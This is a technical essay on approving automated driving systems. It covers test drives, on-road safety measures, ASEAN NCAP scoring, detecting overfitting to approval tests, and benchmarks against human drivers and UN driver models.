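By the statistics above, a 20 km drive without a failure excludes only failure rates above one per 7 km, for people as well as machines. Society accepts the driving test because the examiner knows a great deal about the candidate before the drive begins. The candidate can see, has spent years walking among traffic, and knows without being taught that a child may follow a ball into the road. Millions of similar people have passed the same test, and their crash records are available. The authority therefore starts with strong prior confidence, and the drive only has to rule out gross incompetence.

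None of this carries over to a new ADS. It may handle a complicated roundabout perfectly and then fail to react to roadworks because the cones are missing, a failure that the PlanT 2.0 research model showed in simulation. A person's smooth drive suggests good judgement in situations that the examiner did not see, but we don't know whether the same is true of an ADS. Approving a bad ADS can also have wider consequences than licensing one bad driver, because it can put the same fault into thousands of cars at once.

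Even for people, there is little evidence that the road test predicts crashes. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, finds no marked relation between test performance and crashes in the few studies that exist. It says the question is hard to study because candidates who fail are not allowed to drive alone, so researchers cannot compare their crashes with those of candidates who pass. Researchers also cannot separate the effect of the test from that of the training for it.

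British researchers partly got around this problem because examiners there record minor faults even for candidates who pass. One study found that drivers who passed without a fault crashed as often in the first six months as those who had made minor mistakes. In another, drivers with many minor faults had slightly more crashes than those with few, which the researchers attributed to their driving more. The test may still keep the worst drivers off the road, but a comparison among those who passed cannot show that.

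Repeated failure is more informative. *Attempts at the practical on-road driving test and the hazard perception test* (2011) followed 20,822 young drivers in the Australian state of New South Wales. Those who had failed the road test at least four times had 1.79 times the crash risk of those who passed first time (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.65). The researchers adjusted for differences in background, behaviour and learning experience, though other differences may remain. A licensing office that kept only the final result would lose this information, which is another reason to record every attempt by an ADS.

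The shortage of failures also limits follow-up studies of drivers. Hoggarth (2013) discusses an Australian study of 266 older drivers, in which those who scored in the fail range of a road assessment reported no more crashes over the next 12 months than the others. Hoggarth points out that a year is a short time to measure something as rare as a crash.

Tests that present hazards directly may predict crashes somewhat better. Horswill, Hill and Wetton studied new drivers in Queensland who had to spot developing dangers in traffic videos (*Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*). Those who failed were 25% more likely (confidence interval 6% to 48%) to crash while driving forwards in traffic during the following year. Gotkine (2023) reports on a study of 16,914 young drivers in Ohio who took a virtual driving assessment (*Driving Skills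 at Licensure Can Predict Crashes Early in Licensure*). Those who drove without problems had a crash risk 10% below average.

These effects are modest, and in the New South Wales study, repeated failures in the hazard test predicted crashes about as well as repeated failures in the road test. But a video or simulator can show every candidate the same dangers within half an hour, while the dangers that arise in a road test depend on chance. They also depend on chance when an ADS is taken on a test drive.

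### Objections at the United Nations

Government experts raised several of these problems when OICA used the analogy at the UN. The notes on GlobalAutoRegs are undated, but the discussion probably took place in October 2018, when OICA presented its certification proposal to the subgroup on track tests and audits. The notes are brief, and readers have to piece together some of the arguments from a few words.

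Canada's representative observed that driving tests make new drivers perform the hardest manoeuvres, such as parallel parking, and asked how OICA's approach would deal with new situations. OICA disputed the comparison, saying that real traffic presents more challenging circumstances than those manoeuvres. This is true of traffic in general, but a single drive may not include those circumstances.

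OICA also argued that people are good drivers who cover millions of kilometres for each collision. Kalra and Paddock's American figures support this for injuries, which happen about once per 2 million km, but not for reported crashes, which happen about once per 850,000 km. Both rates count against using a short test drive as proof of human-level safety, because the less often people crash, the further an ADS has to drive to show that it is as safe.

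The British representative objected that a human driver learns after the test but the car does not. OICA replied that cars do learn, and that they learn as a fleet. This is true in the sense that a developer can collect a mistake from one car and send a correction to all of them. But the correction is a software update, so the updated system is no longer exactly the system that was tested. The British representative also said that updates would require continuing validation. The participants seem to have assumed that major updates need a new approval.

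Sweden's representative asked whether vehicles would still comply once in use. The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents carmakers, said that society does not rely on the driving test alone for human drivers either. New drivers must also obey traffic laws, and police and courts can act on bad driving for years afterwards. The council added that testing before the approval stage could also provide assurance.

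A short driving test is acceptable for people partly because their licences can be withdrawn. An authority that wants to rely on a short drive to approve an automated driving system needs a comparable power to restrict or withdraw the approval. The authority would have to act faster than a court does with a bad driver, because every car with the same software may make the same mistake.

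## Measuring and scoring behaviour on the road

An examiner can measure the car's speed, lane position and distance from other vehicles in every encounter, even on a drive too short to produce many failures.

### What an examiner can measure

| Measure | Definition | Could it reveal tuning to a test? |
|---|---|---|
| Following distance | Gap to the vehicle ahead, often divided by the car's own speed to give a time gap | Yes, if the car follows more closely than on the track at the same speed |
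| Time to collision | Time until impact if both vehicles keep their present speeds | Yes, if the car starts to brake later than in similar track runs |
| Lane position | Distance from the lane centre, and any crossing of a line | Yes, if the car holds its lane on test markings but drifts on comparable road markings |
| Gap acceptance | The smallest gap in other traffic that the car uses to change lanes, merge or turn | Yes, if it accepts smaller gaps at speeds the test does not cover |
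| Harsh braking | Braking above a set limit, such as 3 m/s² | Sometimes, but other drivers can also cause it |
| Rule breaches | Speeding, running a red light, crossing a solid line | Only if they occur where signs or markings differ from the test versions |
| Needless stops | Stopping or slowing without a cause in the traffic or road | Yes, if the developer tuned the car on tests that reward braking |
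| Interventions | Moments when the safety driver takes control | Rarely, without a record of what the car was doing |

ASEAN NCAP's *Test Protocol for Intelligent Driving Assistance*, part of a programme that rates new cars for South-East Asia, gives the usual formula for time to collision:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

If a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), the time to collision is 1.8 seconds. Time to collision is undefined when the gap is constant, as when one car follows 5 metres behind another and both are travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s). The following car could not stop in time if the car ahead braked hard. Its time gap of 5 ÷ 27.8 = 0.18 seconds shows this danger, so an examiner needs both measures.

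For lane changes, UN rules define a critical distance to the car approaching from behind in the next lane. Mattas, Vass and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, give the version in UN Regulation 171:

critical distance = (v₂ − v₁) × t + (v₂ − v₁)² ÷ (2 × 3 m/s²) + v₁ × 1 s

Here v₁ is the speed of the car changing lanes, v₂ is the speed of the approaching car and t is the time the approaching driver needs to react, 1.4 seconds. The formula leaves that driver enough room to brake at 3 m/s² and still end up one second behind. UN Regulation 79, an older rule on steering equipment, uses the same formula with t set to 0.4 seconds.

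When a car travelling at 100 km/h changes lanes in front of one approaching at 130 km/h, the critical distance is 51.0 metres under Regulation 171 and 42.7 metres under Regulation 79. Regulation 79, the older rule, isn't necessarily more lenient, because its limit applies when the car crosses the lane marking, whereas Mattas and colleagues measured the distance when the lane change began. The approaching car gains 8.3 metres every second, so the two limits agree if the car changing lanes takes one second to reach the marking. An examiner who measures at the wrong moment can therefore fail a system that should have passed.

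Distance alone does not show how a lane change affects other drivers. Mattas and colleagues recorded 692 lane changes by six cars on a motorway near Nashville, some made by human drivers and others by driver assistance that UN rules did not cover. In 161 of them, another of the team's cars was less than 100 metres behind in the next lane. Both the human drivers and the systems sometimes changed lanes with less than the critical distance. But only one assisted lane change made the driver behind brake harder than 3 m/s², and the people in the cars said at the time that it felt unsafe.

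The study also found that each system moved sideways in almost the same way every time. If an ADS is equally consistent, a few track runs would be enough to describe its normal lane change, and an examiner could easily spot a different movement on the road.

Needless braking is easy to overlook because it rarely causes a collision during the test drive. IIHS (2018) reported that a Tesla Model 3 with driver assistance slowed unexpectedly 12 times in 180 miles, seven of them at tree shadows. The slowing at shadows would not have appeared on a track without trees, and a test that checks only whether the car stops for a target would not have penalised it.

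### Why intervention counts vary

An intervention count depends on the safety driver as well as the system. Suppose an ADS approaches 20 queues and always starts to brake at a time to collision of 2.5 seconds. A safety driver told to take over at 3 seconds will intervene all 20 times, while one who waits until 2 seconds will not intervene at all.

IIHS trains its staff to intervene without waiting for a warning. In the Nashville study, some drivers took back the steering halfway through a lane change, though the videos showed no safety reason to do so. Mattas and colleagues suspect these drivers were impatient.

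*2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), from the American motoring organisation AAA, shows how much a total can leave out. AAA's drivers tested five cars with driver assistance in Los Angeles traffic jams, recorded 533 events and intervened in 451 of them. They intervened all 71 times a car failed to move off after a stop, which is usually just a nuisance, but in only 30 of the 43 cases in which a car did not slow down enough, which could be far more dangerous. A record of interventions alone would omit the other 13 cases.

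AAA's full report, *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), describes how the organisation tried to make the comparison fair. The cars drove the same routes at the same time, and six drivers rotated between them because people differ in what behaviour they tolerate. Four of the cars used their shortest following distance, since longer gaps had encouraged other drivers to cut in. Poor responses to cut-ins were the most common event, so a different following distance could have changed the results considerably.

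The measured event rate also depends on the route and the unit. AAA's drivers noted an event every 3.2 miles, or every 9.1 minutes. If events came just as often per minute at 60 mph, there would be one every 9.1 miles, and the same system would look almost three times better per mile.

A system can also avoid events by handing control back early. AAA found that cars allowing hands-off driving had an event every 7.2 miles, compared with 2.3 miles for the others. But the hands-off systems prompted the driver to hold the wheel every 5.5 miles and worked only on roads the manufacturer had mapped. For an ADS, the examiner should therefore count requests to take over separately from interventions. The examiner should also review each intervention on video and use the speeds and distances to estimate what would have happened without it.

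### Lane changes measured with LiDAR on a French motorway

*Beyond the Proving Ground* (Cellina, Kriston and colleagues, 2026) showed that a team can measure gap acceptance on a public road without the manufacturer's help. In March 2026, the researchers, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested one production car with a lane-change assistant approved under Regulation 79 on the A31 motorway between Dijon and Nancy. The assistant is a driver-assistance system, so the results are not evidence about an ADS.

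The team used three cars. A support car followed the test car at a fixed distance while a faster third car approached in the next lane. When the approaching car drew level with the support car, the test car's driver turned on the indicator to start the lane change. The system was supposed to suppress the lane change if the approaching car would be closer than the critical distance when the test car crossed the lane marking.

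A LiDAR sensor on the roof of one car tracked the other vehicles ten times a second, and the cars also carried cameras and satellite receivers. The paper is inconsistent about which car carried the LiDAR. The team checked the LiDAR against high-precision satellite positions and found a standard deviation of 0.83 metres for position and 1.40 km/h for speed. Both cars had the most precise satellite positions in only 2.3% of the recorded data, so these accuracy figures depend on a small part of the drive.

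Cellina and colleagues started 27 lane changes at speeds of 100 to 130 km/h, with planned distances of 20 to 60 metres. The system completed 18 and suppressed 9. In six of the completed lane changes, the approaching car was closer than Regulation 79 allows. They report this as 33% of the completed lane changes, but three of the 18 took place beyond the LiDAR's range, so the six make up 40% of the 15 they could measure.

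After allowing for measurement error, the team was 99% confident that three of the six broke the limit. It identified the moment of crossing from video only to the nearest second, but this matters less here because all six cases involved small speed differences. At a difference of 5 km/h, the gap changes by 1.4 metres in a second, compared with 8.3 metres at 30 km/h.

When the speeds are nearly equal, the critical distance is little more than the one-second gap, which is about 31 metres at 110 km/h. The testers considered none of the six lane changes dangerous.

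According to Cellina and colleagues, approval under Regulation 79 includes only one test of whether the system suppresses a critical lane change, on a proving ground at less than 100 km/h. The six breaches all fell outside those conditions, as one would expect from a system tuned to the approval test. But a system that always underestimated the risk from cars at a similar speed would produce the same result. The team reports no track runs at the same speeds and distances, so the study can't be used to calculate a performance gap.

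The team claims that the method could support market surveillance, in which authorities check products already on sale. Many lane-change assistants work only on selected motorways, so an authority needs the manufacturer's cooperation to test one on a proving ground, but not on the motorway itself. The study supports the team's claim well.

Cellina and colleagues also consider the LiDAR system suitable for type approval, but this is harder to accept because their trial used one test car and manual timing. The team struggled to achieve the planned distances because the delay between indicating and crossing the lane marking varied. The approaching car's cruise control also slowed it down when the test car began to change lanes. For now, the method seems better suited to finding suspicious behaviour that an authority can then measure more precisely.

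The team staged encounters with its own cars. An ADS examiner could use the same instruments in unstaged traffic, but would have to wait for suitable encounters to happen.

### The same cars on track and road

Two older American studies tested the same models of car with driver assistance on a track and on public roads. Neither was designed to detect overfitting, but both show that directly comparing track and road results can be misleading.

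In the IIHS track tests, five cars travelling at 31 mph with adaptive cruise control on all stopped for a stationary target. On the road, engineers saw every model except the Tesla Model 3 fail at least once to respond to a stopped vehicle. A Mercedes-Benz E-Class travelling at about 55 mph briefly detected a pickup truck at a traffic light, then lost it and kept going until the engineer braked.

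This result could reflect overfitting to the track test or the higher speed, since stopping from 55 mph takes about three times the distance needed at 31 mph with the same braking. The owner's manuals also warned that the systems might not react to vehicles that had already stopped. IIHS would have needed track runs at 55 mph to separate the effect of speed from the effect of the test surroundings.

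AAA's *Evaluation of Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2020) found a similar contrast in lane keeping. On a test track with fresh tarmac and clear markings, all five cars stayed in their lanes consistently. Over about 4,000 miles of public road, AAA's drivers noted 521 events, 73% of which involved lane keeping. The Ford Edge had 151 lane-keeping events and the Cadillac CT6 had 8, over roughly 800 miles each. The track test had not shown such a large difference. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) argues more generally that consumer tests in ideal conditions often overstate performance on real roads.

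The cars hit a simulated broken-down vehicle in 66% of track runs, but AAA recorded only seven failures to slow or stop on the road. The small number of road failures does not show that the systems were safer there, because a car can drive a long way on a motorway without meeting a stationary vehicle in its lane.

Ordinary traffic also interferes with the measurements. For *openACC. An open database of car-following experiments* (2020), Makridis, Mattas and colleagues recorded cars following one another on Italian motorways and later on a Swedish proving ground. On the motorways, other drivers cut in, toll stations split up the line of cars, slow lorries forced the line to overtake, and tunnels weakened the satellite signal. The team used different cars on the proving ground, so the data cannot show whether any one system behaved differently there than on the motorways.

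### A scored drive: the ASEAN NCAP protocol

In ASEAN NCAP's *Evaluation Protocol for Intelligent Driving Assistance*, a drive on public roads determines all 100 points for one part of the assessment. The car takes either a highway test or an urban test, depending on the system. Both tests concern driver assistance.

The highway route in Malaysia is about 79.5 km long and the urban route about 32.9 km. The car drives its route three times, covering roughly 239 km on the highway route or 99 km on the urban one. Departure times include the morning peak and two quieter periods, and the test requires good weather. The instruments must measure distance to within 0.1 metres and speed to within 0.1 km/h, which is much more precise than the LiDAR system in France.

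| Highway test | Points |
|---|---|
| Stop-and-go traffic | 16 |
| Leaving the highway, without and with another vehicle nearby | 17 + 17 |
| Joining the highway, without and with another vehicle nearby | 17 + 17 |
| Choosing the correct branch of a ramp | 16 |
| Speeding, crossing a solid line, not indicating, or entering a wrong lane or route | −0.5 each |
| Unexpected braking or steering, or crossing several lanes at once | −1 each |
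| 1–2, 3–4 or more than 4 interventions | −0.5, −1 or −1.5 |

The urban test divides its 100 points equally between roundabouts and junctions, and a car loses 1 point for running a red light. Deductions cannot exceed 3 points for any one item or 12 in total. A car needs at least 80% for the top rating, "Good", and scores below 50% count as "Poor".

In each situation, the car generally earns full marks if it completes the task without handing over control. It earns 60% if it warns the driver or asks for help in time, and nothing if it fails without asking. This rewards a system for recognising its limits. Because the deductions for interventions are small, a nervous safety driver can't change the rating much.

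If the car meets the same situation several times, ASEAN NCAP removes the lowest 10% of the results, and at least one, before taking the average. Suppose a car joins the highway near another vehicle 18 times, succeeds 15 times and fails three times. Ten per cent of 18 is 1.8, which rounds to 2, so two failures disappear:

score = 15 ÷ 16 × 17 ≈ 15.9 points

The car failed in 17% of its attempts, but the score implies a failure rate of 6%. With only two failures, it would have earned all 17 points, though it could still have lost half a point for the interventions. Removing the worst results protects a car from bad luck with traffic, but it also removes the results an examiner most needs to detect overfitting.

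The published route is a bigger problem because the protocol lists every ramp, roundabout and junction where the examiner scores the car. An authority could use the same scoring on an unseen route with similar roads and traffic, and compare the results.

Even then, the situations might not be comparable. On the highway, another vehicle in the next lane counts as "interfering" if it is up to 60 metres behind or 100 metres ahead, so a merge with a car 90 metres ahead earns the same points as one with a car 5 metres ahead. To measure a performance gap, the examiner would need the recorded distances as well as the points.

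### Checklists and examiners' judgement

ASEAN NCAP makes a deduction if the car brakes or steers "unexpectedly from the driver's perspective". Driving examiners make many judgements of this kind, such as whether a car hesitated too long at a roundabout. A checklist of such points can take account of context that a fixed limit on distance or speed misses, such as a wobbling cyclist who may have made the car wait.

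The UN subgroup on the test drive received a British paper, "AV Driving Behaviour Measurement", in September 2018. GlobalAutoRegs lists the paper and a revised version as coming from the Department for Transport and Meridian, a British organisation for automated-vehicle testing.

The *CAV Safety Benchmarking report* (2021), from the British standards body BSI, reviewed the literature and found little specific, numerical guidance for judging automated vehicles in a given ODD. Guidance for human drivers contained useful principles but was too imprecise for engineers, and mathematical rules for avoiding collisions missed some of what people consider good driving.

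BSI proposed "Digital Commentary Driving", based on an exercise in which human drivers describe aloud what they notice on the road. According to RoadSafe, the car would continuously record what it perceives, what it decides and how it reacts. This record could help examiners find overfitting that the car's movements do not reveal. If a car slows correctly for roadworks but its record contains only the cones and not the barrier, the examiner can try roadworks without cones. As with the car's other internal data, the examiner needs an independent video to check the record.

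Examiners may disagree, and simple percentages can conceal how much. Suppose two examiners watch videos of 100 merges. Each marks 10 as poor, but they agree on only five of these. They also agree that 85 merges were acceptable, so their overall agreement is 90%. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

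A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With a kappa of 0.44, whether a car passes could depend on which examiner scores it.

The lane-change studies offer a limited comparison between people and instruments. In Nashville, both identified the same lane change as unsafe, but in France the testers saw no danger in any of the six lane changes that appeared to break the limit. An examiner should therefore measure distances and speeds with instruments and use a checklist for behaviour such as hesitation or poor cooperation. Two people should score the videos independently, without knowing which roads the developer had prepared for.

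### Matching road encounters to track runs

To pair cut-ins of similar difficulty, the examiner mainly has to match the automated car's speed, the gap and the closing speed at the moment the other vehicle crosses the lane marking. The examiner should decide how much these values may differ within a pair before looking at the results.

The examiner must match road encounters to track runs using values from before the ADS reacts. Suppose the examiner instead uses the shortest time to collision reached in each encounter. An overfitted ADS that brakes late on the road will reach very short times, so the examiner will pair those encounters with the hardest track runs. The late braking will then look like the result of a difficult situation, and the comparison will not show the gap between track and road performance.

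When comparing a track test with a road encounter, the examiner should match the features that make the task harder for any driver, such as speed, distance, rain and visibility, and let others, such as appearance, vary. If the track test used a clean dummy car and the road encounter involved a muddy van, that difference is part of what makes the encounter new. For lane keeping, the examiner should also match the bend, since *OpenLKA* (2025) links deviations to the bend's radius and to how quickly the curvature changes. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) cites track and road studies in which rain and the contrast and reflectivity of lane markings affected lane detection.

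The following example compares two imaginary systems driving at similar speeds in cut-ins with a gap of 15 to 25 metres. A failure is a collision or a necessary intervention.

| System and closing speed | Failures on the track | Failures on the road | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, 10–20 km/h | 2 of 200 (1%) | 1 of 100 (1%) | 0 |
| System A, 30–40 km/h | 4 of 50 (8%) | 8 of 100 (8%) | 0 |
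| System A, all | 6 of 250 (2.4%) | 9 of 200 (4.5%) | +2.1 |
| System B, 10–20 km/h | 1 of 100 (1%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | +1 |
| System B, 30–40 km/h | 15 of 300 (5%) | 6 of 50 (12%) | +7 |
| System B, all | 16 of 400 (4%) | 10 of 250 (4%) | 0 |

An examiner who matched the encounters only by distance would misjudge both systems. System A would appear to have a performance gap of 2.1 points only because half of its road encounters were fast, compared with a fifth of its track runs. System B would appear to have no gap because most of its road encounters were slow and most of its track runs were fast.

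To get one figure for System B, the examiner can weight each gap by the number of road encounters:

performance gap = (200 × 1 + 50 × 7) ÷ 250 = 2.2 percentage points

The report should also include the 7-point gap at higher closing speeds, which does not show in the average. The gap is based on only six failures in 50 encounters. If the true failure rate were 5%, as on the track, six or more failures would still occur about 4% of the time.

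Narrower bands make the comparison fairer but leave fewer encounters in each. Measurement error also limits how narrow the bands can usefully be. At a gap of 15 metres and a closing speed of 10 km/h, the time to collision is 5.4 seconds. An error of 1.4 km/h, the standard deviation of the French LiDAR system, could reduce the calculated time to 4.7 seconds.

Some road encounters will have no matching track run, and these may be the most dangerous. The examiner should still list them, and can reproduce them on the track with the same software. *How to Evaluate Proving Grounds for Self-Driving?* (Chen, Arief and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to assess how well a proving ground can accommodate situations taken from real traffic, which could help the examiner choose one.

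A road encounter copied on the track is still new to the developer, so its result should be kept separate from the results of the known track runs. The copy can help explain a failure on the road. If the ADS also fails on the track, the speed and distance are probably enough to cause the problem. If it passes there repeatedly, the examiner should look at what the copy left out, such as the other vehicle's appearance, the way its driver moved across or the background.

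## Comparing the system with an experienced human driver

Even when an examiner matches road encounters to track runs by speed and distance, the road can be harder in ways that the instruments don't measure. The examiner can check for this by having people drive in both places. Human driving is also the standard for Fontaine's other claim, that an ADS performs comparably to an experienced driver. For either purpose, the authority has to decide which drivers to use.

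### Which driver to use as the reference

Suppose that 95% of the driving in a city is sober and attentive, with one injury crash per million km. The other 5% is drunk, exhausted or distracted, with ten crashes per million km. The average for the city is:

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 crashes per million km

An ADS with 1.2 crashes per million km has a crash rate 17% below this average but 20% above that of the sober and attentive drivers. A manufacturer and a critic could therefore choose different baselines and both quote accurate figures.

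The average human driver is the right reference for predicting whether crashes will fall if the ADS replaces human driving in general, but a low standard for judging how a machine ought to drive. Fontaine's "experienced driver" excludes beginners, but an experienced driver can still be tired or looking at a phone.

The UN rules of 2026 refer instead to a "competent and careful human driver". According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the January draft requires an ADS to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as such a driver. After the June vote, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported UNECE's summary that performance must match or exceed that of a competent human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026)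 reports that the manufacturer must demonstrate this in its safety case.

Governments are still working out how to apply the phrase "competent and careful driver". Britain proposed an explanation of it for the guidance document at the end of May 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs lists the document for official consideration in March 2027. A draft summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they define and apply it, accounting for national differences. They could compare the ADS with a reference driver, assess its behaviour directly, or do both, and the draft does not presume that any approach is better.

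This flexibility makes sense for rules that cover everything from motorway cars to city shuttles. But a manufacturer that compares its system with an average crash rate, a group of drivers and two computer models will probably find that the system beats at least one of them. The authority should therefore ask the manufacturer to commit to a reference before the results are known, and to report any others it has tried.

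For fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's 2022 text defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than with a manually driven vehicle in "comparable transportation services and situations" within the operational design domain (ODD).

The word "services" can change the result of the comparison. Suppose an automated shuttle replaces a minibus with a professional driver, so that the minibus is the comparable service. If minibuses on such routes have 1.5 injury crashes per million km and private cars have 2.5, a shuttle with 2 is safer than the cars but riskier than the minibus it replaces.

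The word "overall" appears to allow a poor result in one situation to offset a good one in another. A shuttle could hit cyclists more often than a minibus does and still have a lower total risk. An authority that applies the competent-and-careful standard to each situation could still object to the cyclist crashes, arguing that a careful driver would have avoided them.

A test drive is far too short to measure a crash rate, so the average driver is of little use as a reference for it. The examiner can still ask how an experienced, attentive driver would have handled the same roads or the same encounter.

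### People driving the same route

The most direct way to compare the ADS with experienced drivers is to have them drive the roads on which the examiner tests it. Suppose the authority selects eight half-hour blocks from its 20-hour drive. In each block, an experienced driver follows the same streets in the same model of car, five minutes before or after the ADS. The examiner counts late brakings, in which a car starts to brake less than 3 seconds before it would otherwise hit the vehicle ahead.

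| Block | Late brakings, ADS | Late brakings, driver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 5.5 | 3.75 | 1.75 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 1.04, which gives the average difference a standard error of:

1.04 ÷ √8 ≈ 0.37

With eight pairs, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.4 standard errors on either side of the mean difference, from 0.9 to 2.6 late brakings per block. The ADS brakes late more often than the human reference, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

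The pairing makes this conclusion possible. Heavy traffic in blocks 3 and 7 raised both counts, and subtracting one from the other removes most of that effect. If the examiner compared the two averages without pairing, the interval would run from −0.7 to 4.2, and the result would be inconclusive.

Differences between drivers are a separate source of uncertainty. Suppose one person drove all eight blocks, and earlier drives have shown that experienced drivers' averages vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 late brakings per block. The person chosen may be unusually good or bad, so the standard error for experienced drivers in general is much larger:

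√(0.37² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.5

The interval now runs from about −1.3 to 4.8. The examiner can say that the ADS brakes late more often than this driver, but not that it does so more often than experienced drivers in general.

If a different person drove each block, the differences between drivers would partly cancel out. The eight results would be more scattered, with a standard deviation of about 1.8, but for the same average difference the interval would still be above zero, at roughly 0.2 to 3.3. It would also apply to experienced drivers as a group. Eight people driving for half an hour each are therefore a better reference than one person driving for four hours.

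The authority should define "experienced" before recruiting anyone, for instance as ten years with a licence, at least 10,000 km a year and no recent at-fault crash. The ADS should set off first in half of the blocks, so that growing traffic does not always favour the same side. Both cars need the same instruments. People who know an examiner is watching may drive more carefully than usual, so they are a poor sample of everyday driving but a reasonable approximation of a careful driver.

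Relying on a single measure can also be misleading. An ADS that drives at 30 km/h on a 50 km/h road would rarely brake late, but it would hold up the traffic behind it. The examiner should also compare journey times and unnecessary stops.

Having an experienced human drive the same route works well for a single test drive, as long as the examiner compares common behaviour and not crashes. This comparison does not reveal overfitting by itself, because the ADS in the table might brake just as late on the test track as on the road.

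### Using drivers to check whether the road was harder

To check for overfitting, the examiner needs to test experienced drivers on the track as well as on the road. Suppose the ADS fails in 1% of the known cut-ins on the track and 6% of new ones on the road, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that experienced drivers fail in 2% of the same cut-ins on the track and 3% of those on the road.

unexplained gap = (6 − 1) − (3 − 2) = 4 percentage points

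The drivers' results suggest that the cut-ins on the road were slightly harder. If the added difficulty affected the ADS as much as it affected the drivers, it accounts for 1 point of the 5-point gap. If the drivers had done equally well on the road and in the test scenarios, difficulty would have been a poor explanation for any of the gap.

The subtraction assumes that a harder road adds the same amount to the drivers' failure rate and the ADS's. A harder road may instead multiply both rates by the same factor. The choice hardly matters in this example, because the drivers' rate rose by half. With the same increase, the ADS would have failed in about 1.5% of the road cut-ins, far below the actual 6%.

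In other cases, the choice between subtraction and a ratio changes the conclusion. If the ADS's rate rises from 4% to 8% and the drivers' rate rises from 1% to 2%, subtraction leaves an unexplained increase of 3 percentage points, but the ratio leaves none because both rates have doubled. The examiner should choose the calculation before the drive and treat the result with caution if the other calculation contradicts it.

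Human failures are also rare. In 200 cut-ins, failure rates of 2% and 3% mean four and six failures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It is more useful to compare when each driver starts to brake.

The track can distort human behaviour too. After one dummy car has cut in, a driver expects the next and brakes early, whereas on the road a cut-in comes as a surprise. The drivers would then seem to find the road much harder than the track, and the examiner would wrongly excuse part of the system's own performance gap between track and road. Using only the first cut-in each person faces, after several uneventful laps, reduces this problem.

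Even a good comparison with human drivers cannot rule out every explanation other than overfitting. For example, a steel bridge might produce confusing radar reflections, which don't affect a human driver. If people cross the bridge without trouble but the ADS brakes unnecessarily, the cause could be a limitation of the radar that tuning on more varied roads might not fix. The examiner can look for similar bridges in the developer's records. If the ADS also brakes on bridges it has crossed many times, a sensor problem is more likely than overfitting.

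### A driver model in the same conflict

An authority can replay a dangerous encounter in simulation with a mathematical model of a driver in place of the ADS, since it cannot recreate the encounter on a public road for a person to try. The replay starts from the recorded speeds and positions. The simulated car keeps a constant speed until the model brakes, and the examiner checks whether the car hits the other vehicle.

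The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) provides two such models to help decide whether a collision was preventable. They cover cut-ins, sudden braking by the vehicle ahead, and cases where that vehicle leaves the lane and reveals another one.

In a cut-in, performance model 1 assumes that the driver notices the other vehicle when its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then needs 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The driver brakes only if less than 2 seconds remain before a collision.

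These values show how much room the model needs. Suppose the car is closing at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), and the other vehicle keeps its speed:

distance closed before braking = 11.1 × 1.15 ≈ 12.8 m

distance closed as the brakes build up ≈ 6.2 m

distance closed under full braking ≈ 5.1 m

total ≈ 24.1 m

The modelled human driver avoids a collision if the gap is at least 24.1 metres when the driver notices the cut-in, and the cut-in then counts as preventable. With a gap of 20 metres, the modelled driver collides. The United Nations acknowledges that an automated driving system may prevent some collisions that the modelled driver could not, and requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another.

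If the driver model reacts too slowly, the benchmark is too lenient. Suppose a careful person would react half a second earlier than the model and so need a gap of only 18.6 metres to avoid a collision, instead of 24.1 metres. An ADS could then collide in cut-ins with gaps between those two distances, where the person would not, and still do no worse than the model.

Performance model 2, also called the Fuzzy Safety Model, estimates how risky the situation is and brakes in proportion, at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and up to 6 m/s² if a collision is imminent. It brakes more gradually and less hard than model 1 but can begin sooner, and neither model steers.

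### Do the models drive like careful people?

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on real near-crashes. They found only one earlier assessment, which used drone footage of ordinary traffic. They also note that the regulation gives no source for the values in model 1, although a Japanese industry document provides some background.

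Their data came from SHRP2, an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving their usual journeys over two years. An earlier team had narrowed 685 cut-in events to 51. It removed cases in which the driver was distracted or steered away instead of braking, because the models represent attentive drivers who only brake. Olleja and colleagues excluded another 13, mostly because of poor video or hidden vehicles, and reconstructed the remaining 38.

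Olleja and colleagues then removed each driver's evasive manoeuvre, kept the car at a constant speed and used each model to determine when it would brake. With Model 1, the car generally braked later than the real drivers had, and crashed in three of the 38 events. With Model 2, it generally braked much earlier, possibly because the model was too sensitive to small sideways movements. They conclude that Model 1 is not as competent and careful as it should be, while Model 2 is too careful.

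The three crashes should be interpreted with caution because the sample consisted of near-crashes, so all 38 drivers had avoided a collision. A model of an average attentive driver could do worse than this group without being unrealistic. The researchers also counted the human response as starting when the car first decelerated at 0.2 m/s². Lifting a foot off the accelerator may be enough to cause that, so the drivers may have braked slightly later than the comparison suggests.

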